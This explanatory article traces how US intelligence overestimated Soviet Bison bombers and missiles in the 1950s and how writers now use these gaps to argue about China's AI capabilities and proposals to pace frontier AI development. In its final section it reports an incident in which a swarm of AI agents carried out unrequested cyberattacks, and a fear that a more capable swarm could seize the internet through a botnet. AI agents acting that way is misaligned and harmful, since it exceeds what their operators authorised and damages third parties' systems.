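# The 1950s bomber gap as a warning against inflating China's AI capabilities

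## What was the bomber gap, and how did the estimates get so high?

The bomber gap was the mistaken American belief in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. At the peak of the alarm, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 800 heavy bombers by 1960, including 500 of a new jet type, the Bison. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Writers on AI policy now cite the episode, usually alongside the missile gap (a similar mistake about intercontinental missiles a few years later), to warn against overstating what Chinese AI can do.

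In the mid-1950s, intercontinental missiles were still in development, so bombers were the main means of carrying a nuclear weapon from one superpower to the other. A large bomber fleet could strike cities and, more worrying to American planners, hit the other side's bombers on the ground. Soviet weapons development had already beaten American forecasts twice. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, the CIA's own history of its spy planes (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years sooner than US experts had predicted, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test.

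Agents, wiretaps and intercepted letters yielded almost nothing about the Soviet Union, so analysts leaned on German scientists and prisoners of war returning from Soviet captivity. The best photographs of the interior came from the German air force during the Second World War, and they stopped at the Urals. American aircraft took some pictures along the borders, but Soviet fighters began shooting the planes down in 1950. That left the public parades, where new aircraft flew over Moscow in front of foreign attachés. American analysts prized these displays, according to the CIA's later history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, although Soviet officials controlled what visitors saw.

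An American military attaché first spotted the Myasishchev M-4, a four-engine jet bomber that NATO called the Bison, in 1953 at Ramenskoye airfield south of Moscow. It appears in early US documents as the Type 37. One flew over Moscow on May Day 1954. It appeared to match the B-52, the American heavy jet bomber just entering production, and it was plainly a Soviet design, unlike the older Tu-4, which was a copy of the American B-29. By that summer, Pedlow and Welzenbach write, American newspapers and magazines were running its picture beside articles on growing Soviet airpower. Nobody in Washington knew that the aircraft fell well short of its intended range and could not attack most of the United States and fly home again.

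The official forecast stayed modest for another year. The 1954 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. An NIE is the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, though an agency may record its dissent in it.

### Ten aircraft become 247

In late April 1955, Western observers watched Soviet crews rehearse for the May Day parade and saw as many as ten Bison bombers flying in formation. The National Security Council, the president's senior committee on defence and foreign policy, heard the news in a 27 April briefing titled *May Day* (1955). Until then, analysts had expected series production to start in the third quarter of 1955 and 50 of the bombers to be in service by mid-1957. The briefing gave the Air Force's preliminary revisions to those figures. It did not explain how each new figure led to the next,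 but the assumptions are easy enough to infer from the numbers.

1. *Ten in the air, so "at least seventeen" in existence.* The Air Force assumed that a fleet never flies all at once, because some aircraft are always under repair, in testing or otherwise unavailable. Ten out of seventeen means that about 59 percent were flying. That is a sensible rule for an established squadron. It is a poor one for a brand-new aircraft that a government wants to show off, when every machine that can fly may well be in the parade.
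2. *Seventeen by April, so production began in August 1954.* This implies roughly two aircraft a month over nine months. It moved the start of production forward by about a year, and here the Air Force was right, since production did begin in 1954.
3. *Fifty-five by the end of 1955.* Another 38 aircraft in eight months is nearly five a month, more than double the earlier rate. No observer had seen such an increase. The calculation presumably followed the way output usually climbs on a new production line.
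4. *A peak of 13 a month, and 247 built by the end of 1957.* For this to happen the Soviet leaders had to want a fleet of that size, give it the factories and engines, and remain satisfied with the aircraft for three years.

As a rough calculation, if the ten Bisons were the only ones and the Air Force's growth curve started from ten instead of seventeen, the total for the end of 1957 would fall in proportion, from 247 to about 145. An overcount of seven aircraft in April 1955 thus becomes an overcount of about a hundred less than three years later. If production also held steady instead of speeding up, ten aircraft in nine months would be a little over one a month, and the Soviet Union would have had about 46 by the end of 1957, close to what the old estimate implied. Even seventeen aircraft and a steady rate would have given only about 77. The inflated count therefore explains part of the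 error, but most of the 247 came from the assumption that production would accelerate, and the parade provided no evidence for that.

The same rehearsals had revealed a second new heavy bomber, a four-engine turboprop that NATO came to call the Bear. The briefers admitted that the intelligence community was "at a loss to explain" it, because if the Bison was already in production, a tanker to refuel it in flight seemed a more pressing need than another bomber. The CIA history concludes that the Soviet air force apparently never regarded the Bison as satisfactory, which would explain the second bomber. Analysts in 1955 instead counted the Bear as an addition to the threat.

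### The forecast of May 1955 and the air show of July

Three weeks after the briefing, the agencies approved a new NIE, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955). It credited the Soviet Union with 20 Bisons in mid-1955 and forecast 80 in mid-1956, 200 in mid-1957 and 400 by mid-1959, along with 300 turboprops. The forecast for jet heavy bombers in mid-1959 had quadrupled since the previous year.

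The estimators acknowledged that they had "no firm intelligence" on the mix of aircraft the Soviet Union planned. They listed three assumptions: that the authorised number of long-range aircraft would not change, that the Bear was in series production, and that the Soviet Union was devoting a major effort to a massive intercontinental attack force. Under the first assumption, the forecast's authorised strengths for old and new types together come to exactly 1,400 for every year from 1955 to 1960. As the obsolete Tu-4s retired, the analysts filled their places with Bisons, Bears and jet medium bombers. The figure of 400 Bisons therefore came largely from dividing up a fixed total. If the Soviet leaders preferred a smaller bomber force, or wanted to spend the money on missiles, the method could not reflect that.

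All this happened before July 1955, when Soviet bombers flew over the crowd at Moscow's Aviation Day, the event that popular accounts usually blame. In the usual telling, ten Bisons passed the reviewing stand, flew out of sight and came back with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, writes that the same ten aircraft, a mix of Bears and Bisons, flew past six times and observers counted 60. In the CIA history, ten Bisons circled the stand in different formations and looked like at least 20, from which analysts could infer a total of up to 40.

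The three stories cannot all be right, and the classified estimates help somewhat in choosing between them. In March 1956 the agencies estimated that operational units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears as of that January. The CIA history's figures fit these estimates well, but Krepon's do not. If analysts had believed they saw 60 heavy bombers and had applied the April ratio of ten to seventeen, they would have credited the Soviet Union with about 100, not the 75 they reported. The version with 28 falls in between, but it requires 18 real Bisons, and the CIA history says the ten were probably all that had been built. The most modest version looks the most likely, though some aircraft could have existed outside operational units, so this is not proof.

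It is harder to establish whether anyone meant to deceive. Krepon treats the flypast as a bogus display, "deterrence on the cheap". The CIA history more cautiously reports that the crisis "was subsequently attributed" to a deception, and takes its details from the historian Lawrence Freedman. Neither Krepon nor the CIA history cites a Soviet order or a Soviet airman's recollection. A trick is entirely plausible, because Soviet officials managed these occasions closely. But aircraft at air shows do fly repeated circuits, and the ten Bisons that prompted the April revision had been in the air together, so that revision did not require a trick.

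The show also changed the official numbers less than its fame suggests. The next estimate, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (6 March 1956), forecasts 400 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1959, the same as the estimate written two months before the show. (The earlier paper counted authorised strength and the later one actual strength, so the match is slightly less exact than it looks.) The 40 Bisons thought to be in service were, if anything, slightly behind the schedule the agencies had drawn up in May 1955. Aviation Day probably changed the mood in the press and in Congress instead.

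### Where the figure of 800 comes from

The estimate of 800 Soviet bombers by 1960 developed more slowly than popular histories often claim. In their account, analysts extrapolated from the 28 aircraft of July 1955 to 800 Bisons. In the documents, the figure goes back at least to CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), a special estimate dated 15 January, and it combines 500 Bisons with 300 Bears.

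| Date of estimate | Bisons thought to be in service | Bisons forecast | Bears forecast | Forecast for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | – | about 100 jet heavy bombers | – | mid-1959 |
| May 1955 | 20 | 400 | 300 | mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | about 40 (January 1956) | 400 | 300 | mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | 40 (October 1956) | 500 | 300 | mid-1960 |

The second column shows that the agencies thought about 40 Bisons were in service at the start of 1956 and 40 in October. The May 1955 forecast had called for 80 by mid-1956. The fleet was half its predicted size and apparently not growing, yet the agencies raised their long-term forecast by 100.

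They pointed out that the number of long-range bomber regiments had risen from 48 to 61 in nine months, that newer aircraft were replacing the old Tu-4s, and that there were signs of work on in-flight refuelling. They also argued that the mere development of the two bombers implied an intent to build many of them, and that a fleet of 800 was consistent with American analysts' own estimate of Soviet "strategic requirements". They acknowledged one large condition, that the Soviet Union would have to shift more of its aircraft industry to heavy bombers than it then had.

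In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief rejected the estimate that the Soviet Union would have 500 Bisons by mid-1960. He pointed out that it had 40 and would have to add more than ten a month to reach that number. The evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had been "roughly constant for some time". He proposed a range of 180 to 500 instead. The low end assumed that production continued at the current pace. The high end, which was the figure in the main text, assumed that every factory ran at or near its best and that further factories were converted from other aircraft.

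That footnote comes close to describing a worst-case assessment, an estimate that fills gaps in the evidence with the most dangerous possibility instead of the most likely one. But the agencies did not think they were writing worst cases. In May 1955 they called their figures "the most probable", and in January 1957 they stated that they were not giving the maximum force the Soviet Union could build if it prepared for war on a fixed date. Yet wherever evidence ran out (on how many aircraft were missing from the parade, how fast the factories would speed up, how many bombers Moscow wanted), they chose an assumption that raised the estimate. Several such assumptions together can produce something close to a worst case even if nobody intends it.

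The caveats also weakened over time. In March 1956, the agreed text of the CIA estimate included a warning that the agencies "cannot say with confidence" that the Soviet Union would have the forces described. Ten months later, nearly the same sentence appeared only in a footnote. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff wanted to add it, but Air Force intelligence did not join them.

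The agencies took almost three months to agree on the NIE of August 1956, which came in between. Their own review, CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956), listed current heavy bomber strength and the future size of the long-range air force among the hardest questions to resolve. It also noted that longer-range military predictions still suffered from a "lack of direct evidence".

### Who gained from high numbers

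The Air Force had the clearest interest in a high estimate. It flew the American bombers, wanted more of them, and had produced the April 1955 calculation. Calls for more bombers predated the Bison. According to Arms Control Wonk, a presidential commission on air policy asked in January 1948 for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was trying to hold down budget deficits and thought the Soviet threat was inflated. A Soviet lead in bombers was the strongest argument against his position.

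In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on American airpower. The hearings concluded that the Soviet Union already had more bombers of the B-52 class than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 on, and added, "If he is stronger, he may feel that he should attack." The columnist Stewart Alsop warned of a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental aircraft, and Henry Kissinger, in a 1957 book, cited the Air Force witnesses for the view that by 1959 the United States would be "in dire peril".

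The secret estimates were too high, but they did not support this. In March 1956 the agencies credited the Soviet Union with about 75 heavy bombers of both types and called the evidence that Bears had reached operational units "tenuous". The CIA estimate of May 1955, with its 400 Bisons, had also judged that the Soviet Union would almost certainly be unable by 1960 to start a general war with any assurance of success, because it could not count on escaping an even more devastating counterblow. LeMay's reasoning from bomber numbers to an attack left out that judgement. Threat inflation, meaning presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports, is easier to see in the public testimony than in the secret estimates, because doubts recorded in the classified papers were left out at the hearing.

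There is little evidence that the high estimates were made in bad faith. LeMay commanded the force that a surprise attack would have hit first, so he had reason to prepare for the larger number of bombers regardless of the effect on his budget. The Army was not impartial either, since it competed with the Air Force for defence money and stood to benefit from a smaller bomber threat. Its dissent deserves credit because production figures supported it.

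The analysts also had a respectable reason to aim high. They had been late on the atomic bomb, and late again on the start of Bison production. With that record, no photographs and a possible surprise attack to think about, they would naturally have feared a low guess more than a high one. And the agencies did cut the forecast once better evidence came in. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son and aide later compared two successive NIEs. The 1957 estimate gave 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, and the 1958 estimate gave 100 to 200.

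## How was the error discovered, and what had it cost?

In July 1956, the U-2, a CIA reconnaissance aircraft, provided the photographs that American analysts had lacked in 1955. It flew at about 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. President Eisenhower was reluctant to send it into Soviet airspace because he feared the flights could start a war. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, he agreed mainly because he needed to confirm or disprove the claims about Soviet bombers and missiles. He allowed ten days of flights.

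CIA pilots flew over the Soviet Union five times between 4 and 10 July. The first flight went to Leningrad and passed over several major airfields to count Bisons. The second photographed the Fili factory in Moscow, which built the Bison, and the test airfield at Ramenskoye. Two flights on 9 July covered Ukraine and Belorussia, though a broken camera shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. The last flight covered Crimea. On 10 July the Soviet government protested, and the White House stopped the flights.

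The CIA's photo-interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. They found no Bison bombers at any of the nine long-range bomber bases in the pictures, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, later called these pictures "million-dollar" photography. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the interpreters could now end the controversy.

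The U-2 photographs of nine empty bases made the Air Force's own figure of almost 100 Bisons hard to believe, but they did not disprove the estimate the agencies had agreed on. That estimate was about 40 Bisons in service at the start of 1956, and it was still 40 for October, after the interpreters had finished studying the photographs. Forty bombers could easily fit on a few airfields that the U-2 had not photographed. The photographs were even less use for judging the forecast, since nobody could tell from an empty runway in 1956 how many bombers the Soviet government would order by 1960. The agencies had had the photographs for months when they raised their forecast to 500 Bisons in January 1957.

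The CIA director's office also considered the matter unresolved. Its memorandum of 21 November, *Reconnaissance* (1956), described "large gaps" in what the United States knew about Soviet capabilities. The office was arguing for more reconnaissance, so it had reason to stress the gaps, but five flights over the western edge of a huge country had plainly left many.

### Thirty Bisons on one airfield

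In one popular account, the U-2 initially made the error worse. The pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bisons at a single base on 9 July 1956, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases to produce the high forecast of November 1957. According to this account, Knutson had photographed the entire fleet.

Knutson identified the base as Engels, which is on the Volga, well east of the routes that Pedlow and Welzenbach describe. Some writers therefore place the sighting at an airfield near Leningrad, but the Leningrad flight took place on 4 July, not 9 July. Either the date or the place must be wrong. The sighting itself could still be genuine, since 30 Bisons on one airfield would be consistent with none at nine others.

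The multiplication is much harder to believe. Thirty Bisons at each of just nine bases would make 270, far more than any estimate of the existing fleet from the following year. The November 1957 forecast rested on different reasoning, which it explained in some detail.

### Why the forecast outlasted the photographs

The CIA's Board of National Estimates, which drafted the NIEs, reviewed its bomber forecast in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (16 May 1957). The August 1956 NIE had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957. The board now thought there were 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. It agreed that the lower numbers cast doubt on the forecast of 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

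The board nevertheless advised against correcting the estimate immediately. More evidence was likely to arrive over the summer, and there were inconclusive signs that Bison production was finally increasing. The board also did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from those for submarines and missiles. These were reasonable grounds for waiting, but the figure of 800 stayed in place for six months after the people responsible for it had begun to doubt it.

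CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), the NIE of 12 November, replaced the earlier estimate. By then the agencies had "unusually good evidence" on the one factory known to build Bisons, which had produced 65 by mid-1957. Evidence on the Bear was thinner and suggested that about 50 had been built. From these totals the agencies inferred that operational units had about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears, or 90 heavy bombers.

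They then gave a range of 90 to 150. The top of the range assumed as many as 90 Bisons and 60 Bears. For that many Bisons to exist, a second, unidentified factory had to be building them, and the agencies acknowledged that they had "almost no evidence" of one. They forecast 150 to 250 heavy bombers for mid-1958 and 400 to 600 for mid-1960, with no further growth through mid-1962. (Popular accounts sometimes turn this into more than 600 Bisons by the mid-1960s. The forecast stopped at 1962, and it counted Bisons, Bears and tankers together.)

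Even the low end of that forecast, an increase from 90 aircraft in mid-1957 to 400 three years later, required building almost nine a month. Soviet factories had built about 115 heavy bombers of both types in roughly three years, or a little over three a month. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Joint Staff objected in a footnote that even the lower figures needed an increase in production that was "not yet evident". The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented because he thought the forecast was too low. He thought all 400 to 600 aircraft would be bombers, and that the Soviet Union would have another 300 to 500 tankers by mid-1961.

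The estimate oddly forecast that the bomber fleet would more than quadruple, even though the agencies behind it had already found a good explanation for the low production. If output was as low as most of the evidence indicated, they thought technical trouble might be part of the reason, but that Soviet planners had more likely "deliberately decided on a relatively modest heavy bomber program". They reasoned that war seemed unlikely, the bombers were expensive, medium bombers could reach the United States on one-way missions in an emergency, and missiles were on their way. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been telling the public that missiles were making bombers less important.

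### The search for more factories

In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, reviewed the forecast and reported that the Bison programme appeared to be winding down and that the numbers should fall. The Air Force was not persuaded. In May it suggested that factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk were building the missing bombers and delivering them to bases that no U-2 had yet photographed, including Engels. Macia's *Memorandum, Macia to Chairman, Ad Hoc Requirements Committee, Heavy Bomber Targets* (1958) took this proposal to the committee that chose the U-2's targets. The CIA's undated target list, *Highest Priority Targets*, includes Engels among the bases where photographs might help count heavy bombers, and Kuybyshev among the production sites.

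The Air Force's new suggestion could be tested, because it named places that a camera could check, unlike the unidentified factory of November 1957. But whenever the Americans failed to find the bombers in one place, the Air Force could suppose that they were in another. The hypothesis was also weak, since the CIA estimate had already reported that other factories capable of building heavy bombers were still making medium bombers or preparing to make transports and tankers.

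The agencies cut the forecast before anyone had photographed the Kuybyshev factory. Their December 1958 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the Soviet force at 100 to 125 heavy bombers, counting both Bisons and Bears. John Eisenhower noted in his comparison for the White House that the agencies now believed the Soviet Union had probably given up on a rapid build-up with its existing models.

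| Date of assessment | Heavy bombers thought to be in service | Forecast for 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| May 1957 | 65–85 | about 800 (in doubt, but unchanged) |
| November 1957 | 90–150 | 400–600 |
| December 1958 | 100–125 | 100–200 |

The forecast fell by at least three-quarters over these 19 months, but the estimate of the existing force did not shrink. The agencies had mostly been wrong about future production, and it took several years of low production to convince them of this.

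By June 1959 little disagreement remained about Soviet bomber production. Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had built about 100 Bisons, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Most agencies thought output had fallen to about one a month. The Air Force thought it was two, though four years earlier it had expected 13 a month.

On 6 December 1959 a British pilot, Robert Robinson, flew a U-2 over Engels and the Kuybyshev factory, and his photographs showed no sign of the missing bombers. Some accounts link Dulles's "million-dollar" remark to this flight. Pedlow and Welzenbach more convincingly link it to the photographs of bomber bases taken in July 1956. By December 1959 Dulles had already given the council a total of about 100 bombers, so another photograph confirming it would have been less valuable.

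### Figures that nobody could explain

After the Soviet protest of July 1956, the White House told Dulles to keep the U-2 secret from everyone outside the executive branch and from anyone inside it who did not need to know. President Eisenhower worried about the Soviet reaction, but worried more that Americans would learn their country had violated international law.

In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production without being able to say where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, and others that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Both suspicions were plausible, because the Air Force and the president had long been fighting over the budget. The photographs could have helped to settle the question, but nobody was allowed to mention them. The matter was evidently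 still sensitive the following March, when the agency's legislative counsel was on the short distribution list for CIA's *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957).

The secrecy also affected the CIA's own work. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that clearance to see U-2 photographs came with a particular job, and the pictures stayed in a secure room. CIA publications could not use the information, so many analysts wrote about the Soviet Union without some of the best evidence.

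Secrecy probably explains the continued alarm in Congress better than it explains the official forecast. Analysts had very good evidence on Bison production, yet the November 1957 estimate still predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers. The analysts were reluctant to conclude from low production that the Soviet Union did not want many of these aircraft.

### Why Moscow built so few

Total Bison production is usually given as 93, which agrees with the "fewer than 100" in the CIA's later history. A figure of about 125 also circulates. American estimates from the time do not quite rule it out, because Dulles's total of about 100 in June 1959 was approximate and production had not yet ended. (The December 1958 estimate of 100 to 125 is not comparable, because it includes Bears.) The lower figure has better support, but even 125 would be only a quarter of the 500 that the agencies had forecast for mid-1960.

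The Bison's range was about 8,000 kilometres, roughly the one-way distance from Moscow to Washington. In-flight refuelling and starting from the far north-east of Siberia helped, but in June 1959 only about twelve improved Bisons in service could fly there and back, and they had to refuel once. The Bear was the only Soviet bomber that could make the round trip without refuelling, according to CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a briefing for the same council meeting. The Soviet Union had built 50 to 60 Bears and had stopped making them early in 1957.

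Dulles told the council that the low production was extremely difficult to explain. The CIA's later history points to the Soviet air force's apparent dissatisfaction with the Bison and to the Soviet leadership's decision, by the late 1950s at the latest, to concentrate on intercontinental missiles. Soviet bomber forces had also traditionally prepared for war in Europe and Asia, and for that purpose factories had built 1,800 to 1,900 Badgers, jet medium bombers that could reach the United States only on a one-way mission.

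American analysts had underestimated the Badger. In November 1957 they found that both its production and the number in service were well above their expectations. The fixed total of 1,400 long-range aircraft that they had used in 1955 was close to the December 1958 estimate of about 1,450 bombers. Their mistake was to assume that so many of those aircraft would be meant for attacking America.

### What the scare cost

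The bomber gap did not cause most of the US Air Force's bomber buildup, although popular accounts often blame it for the fleet's peak of more than 2,500 aircraft. The B-47, a medium bomber of which the United States built over 2,000, entered service in 1953, a year before the Bison flew over Moscow. The B-52 was also entering production before anyone claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The scare may still have made the B-52 programme larger and faster. Air Force staff pressed for quicker production, and in early 1956 their chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, told a Senate committee that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s. He expected the Soviet lead to last "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting". The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s, at least six for every Bison. Some of the B-52s were presumably built in response to Soviet bombers that did not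 exist, but it is hard to say how many, because American strategy relied on nuclear bombers and would have required a large fleet anyway.

The July 1956 photographs limited the extra spending. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that the photographs enabled the White House to refuse Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up". Secret evidence was enough for this because Eisenhower could turn down his own Air Force without convincing Congress or the public.

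The overflights were themselves a provocation. On 19 July 1956 Eisenhower told Dulles that if the Soviet Union did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". He later allowed the flights to resume, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. It captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and put him on public trial.

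## Who compares Chinese AI to the bomber and missile gaps, and what do they argue?

Most writers who compare Chinese AI to a Cold War scare refer to the missile gap or treat the bomber and missile gaps as one. The missile gap was the mistaken American belief, from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It took hold just as the intelligence agencies began to cut their bomber forecasts.

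### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first ICBM, and in October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. President Eisenhower told the public that the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air", and his popularity fell sharply, as Arms Control Wonk recounts. On 7 November a committee of outside experts, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, gave Eisenhower a secret report. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles could destroy the American bomber force on the ground, and recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years. Newspapers reported its main points before the end of the year.

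In August 1958 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The estimate concerned what Soviet industry could do rather than what Soviet leaders had decided to do. That same month Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the administration over the missile gap in a Senate speech, and he raised the issue again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

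Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, largely settled the question in September 1961, by which time Kennedy was president.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Air Force view | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 | – | 1960 |
| August 1958 | 500 | – | 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | about 120 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | mid- to late 1961 |
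| Later count | 4 | – | 1961 |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time. The bomber forecast had been about five times too high, and the missile forecast was even less accurate.

The bomber and missile gaps show that the same agencies could make the same kind of mistake twice in a few years, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single error. Finding the first error did not prevent the second. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) treats the disappointing Soviet bomber programme as a missed clue to how few missiles Soviet industry could build. Predictions of 500 missiles a year came instead from extrapolating American economic capacity. The bomber correction may even have made the missile forecast easier to believe. In November 1957 the agencies had explained low bomber production partly by the missiles they expected,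 so fewer bombers could look like a sign of more missiles.

Still, the two gaps are not independent tests, because the same secrecy and many of the same people lay behind both. The missile gap also had causes that the bomber gap lacked, or had in a weaker form. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the missile gap, lists deceptive Soviet announcements and real Soviet success in testing among the causes, along with secrecy, poor intelligence collection and biased analysis. The Soviet Union did test an ICBM before the United States did, but it then built very few.

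### Early comparisons with AI

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl applied the example of the missile gap to AI in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022. They describe the American ICBM and atomic bomb programmes as "sprints", or rushes to build a new weapon, that rested on a mistake about the enemy. Many scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared a Nazi bomb, although Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942.

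Their main evidence on missiles comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation analyst, who wrote that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. Four is closer to the truth, but the figure the agencies agreed on and gave Kennedy in that September's NIE was 10 to 25 launchers. The ten-to-one American advantage that Ellsberg describes came after several years of rapid American buildup, so it cannot show what the balance would have been without that buildup. It does show that the feared Soviet first strike was impossible at the time.

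Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, so a sprint can be sensible even when it rests on a mistaken view of the enemy. They want vigorous intelligence-gathering and a sober reading of the results. They apply this to what they call the "frothier warnings" of an "AI gap" with China, and argue that, as of 2022, the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent.

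Christopher Mouton, an engineer at RAND, argues in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) that people treat every American deficit as a threat to national survival without asking which ones matter. His list of supposed deficits includes an "artificial intelligence gap", a "cobalt gap" and an "agility gap". The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American officials plan to survive a nuclear war in mine shafts and worry that the Soviets will have better ones. Mouton does not claim that the gaps he lists are imaginary, and says none is as laughable as the one in the film. His criticism would therefore hold even if American estimates of Chinese AI were accurate.

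Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan has warned against repeating with AI the erroneous "bomber-missile gap" assessment of the early 1960s. According to his CNAS profile, *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, he set up the Pentagon's Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military use, and was the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. This background gives his warning some weight, since he is hardly a sceptic about military AI and his former employer stood to gain from a large Chinese threat. In the CNAS podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), he also challenged the idea of an "AI arms race".

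His date, the early 1960s, fits the missile gap better than the bomber gap. The bomber gap belongs to 1955–57, and the agencies had cut the bomber forecast by the end of 1958. The missile forecasts placed the Soviet lead in the early 1960s, and *What About the Missile Gap?*, a Time report from the period, refers to "the ICBM gap of the early 1960s". That error was also over by late 1961.

The anthropologist Roberto González quoted Shanahan's warning in a 2024 newspaper article that also gives a cost of $5.8 trillion. That figure matches the total in Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*, which is $5,821 billion in 1996 dollars. The total covers every American nuclear weapons programme from 1940 onwards, including the wartime bomb project, so it doesn't give a separate cost for the bomber and missile gaps. About $340 billion of it is future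 spending on dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste. In *Atomic Audit*, the book behind the figure, Schwartz lists overreaction to the Soviet threat as one of several causes of the spending, along with pork-barrel politics and the wish for nuclear superiority.

### The pacing debate

The comparison became more pointed in September 2026, when leading figures in the AI industry began calling for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed "pacing", which means developing the most capable models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked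 for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

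Amodei argues that the democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he argues, China could pull ahead and be able to dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses this passage at length.

Amodei's rule makes it important to estimate China's AI capabilities accurately. Suppose the American lead is nine months, but officials overestimate China and believe the lead is only three. Companies following the rule would slow down by three months and give up six months of safety work that they could have done without falling behind. If the lead is three months, but officials underestimate China and believe it is nine, the same companies would slow down by nine months and end up six months behind.

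Amodei hopes that pacing will provide "an extra year or two", but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research and development at only a few months. If Parrack is right, the rule cannot provide that much time unless the lead grows or China also slows down. This is presumably part of why Amodei combines talks with China and strict controls on chip exports in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

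Critics objected within days that any slowdown would help China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is one example. Thiessen (2026) made the fullest case in *The AI danger that matters most?*, using the missile race to argue for speed. He wrote that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in ICBMs, the United States could have caught up by building more of them, but that a lead in AI might be permanent because better AI helps to build still better AI. He took this argument from Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes AI-driven weapons.

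If Thiessen and Brose are right, underestimating China is much worse than overestimating it, and planning for the worst case makes sense. But people in the 1950s also felt that they could not fall behind and catch up later. The Gaither committee feared that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers before they took off, which would have been just as hard to reverse. Fear of an irreversible defeat made high estimates attractive without making them accurate. Likewise, the harm a Chinese lead would do is not evidence that one is near.

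In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, published by the online forum Just Security on 6 October 2026, Ben Vagle argues that people who say pacing would let China "win the AI race" have misread Beijing's capabilities. This is the most direct use of the comparison so far, because Vagle is answering a specific objection to pacing, while Belfield and Ruhl warned about AI races in general. If he is right, the objection fails even if a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Thiessen says, because the United States has more room to slow down than Thiessen supposes.

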